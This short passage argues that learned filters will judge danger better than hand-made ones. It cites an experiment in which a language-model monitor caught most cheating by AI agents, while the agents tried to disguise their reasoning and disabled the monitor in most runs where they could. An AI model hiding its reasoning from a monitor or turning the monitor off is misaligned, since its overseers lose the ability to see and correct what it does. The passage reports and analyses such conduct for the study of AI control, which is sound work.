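Sutton's bitter lesson supports using learning in the filter, because it suggests that learned filters will eventually judge danger better than hand-made ones. This has already begun where danger is hard to put into a formula, as with Waymo's checking layer. Hudson's experiment provides an example relevant to shutdown. Its monitor was a language model, with no hand-coded definition of cheating, and it caught almost every attempt. The models tried to disguise their reasoning, but this did not defeat the monitor.

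Yet those models disabled that monitor in most runs where they were able to. The monitor's skill came from learning, but it could stop the models only if they couldn't turn it off. More computation could improve the monitor's judgment without making it harder to disable, and it would also improve the agents.
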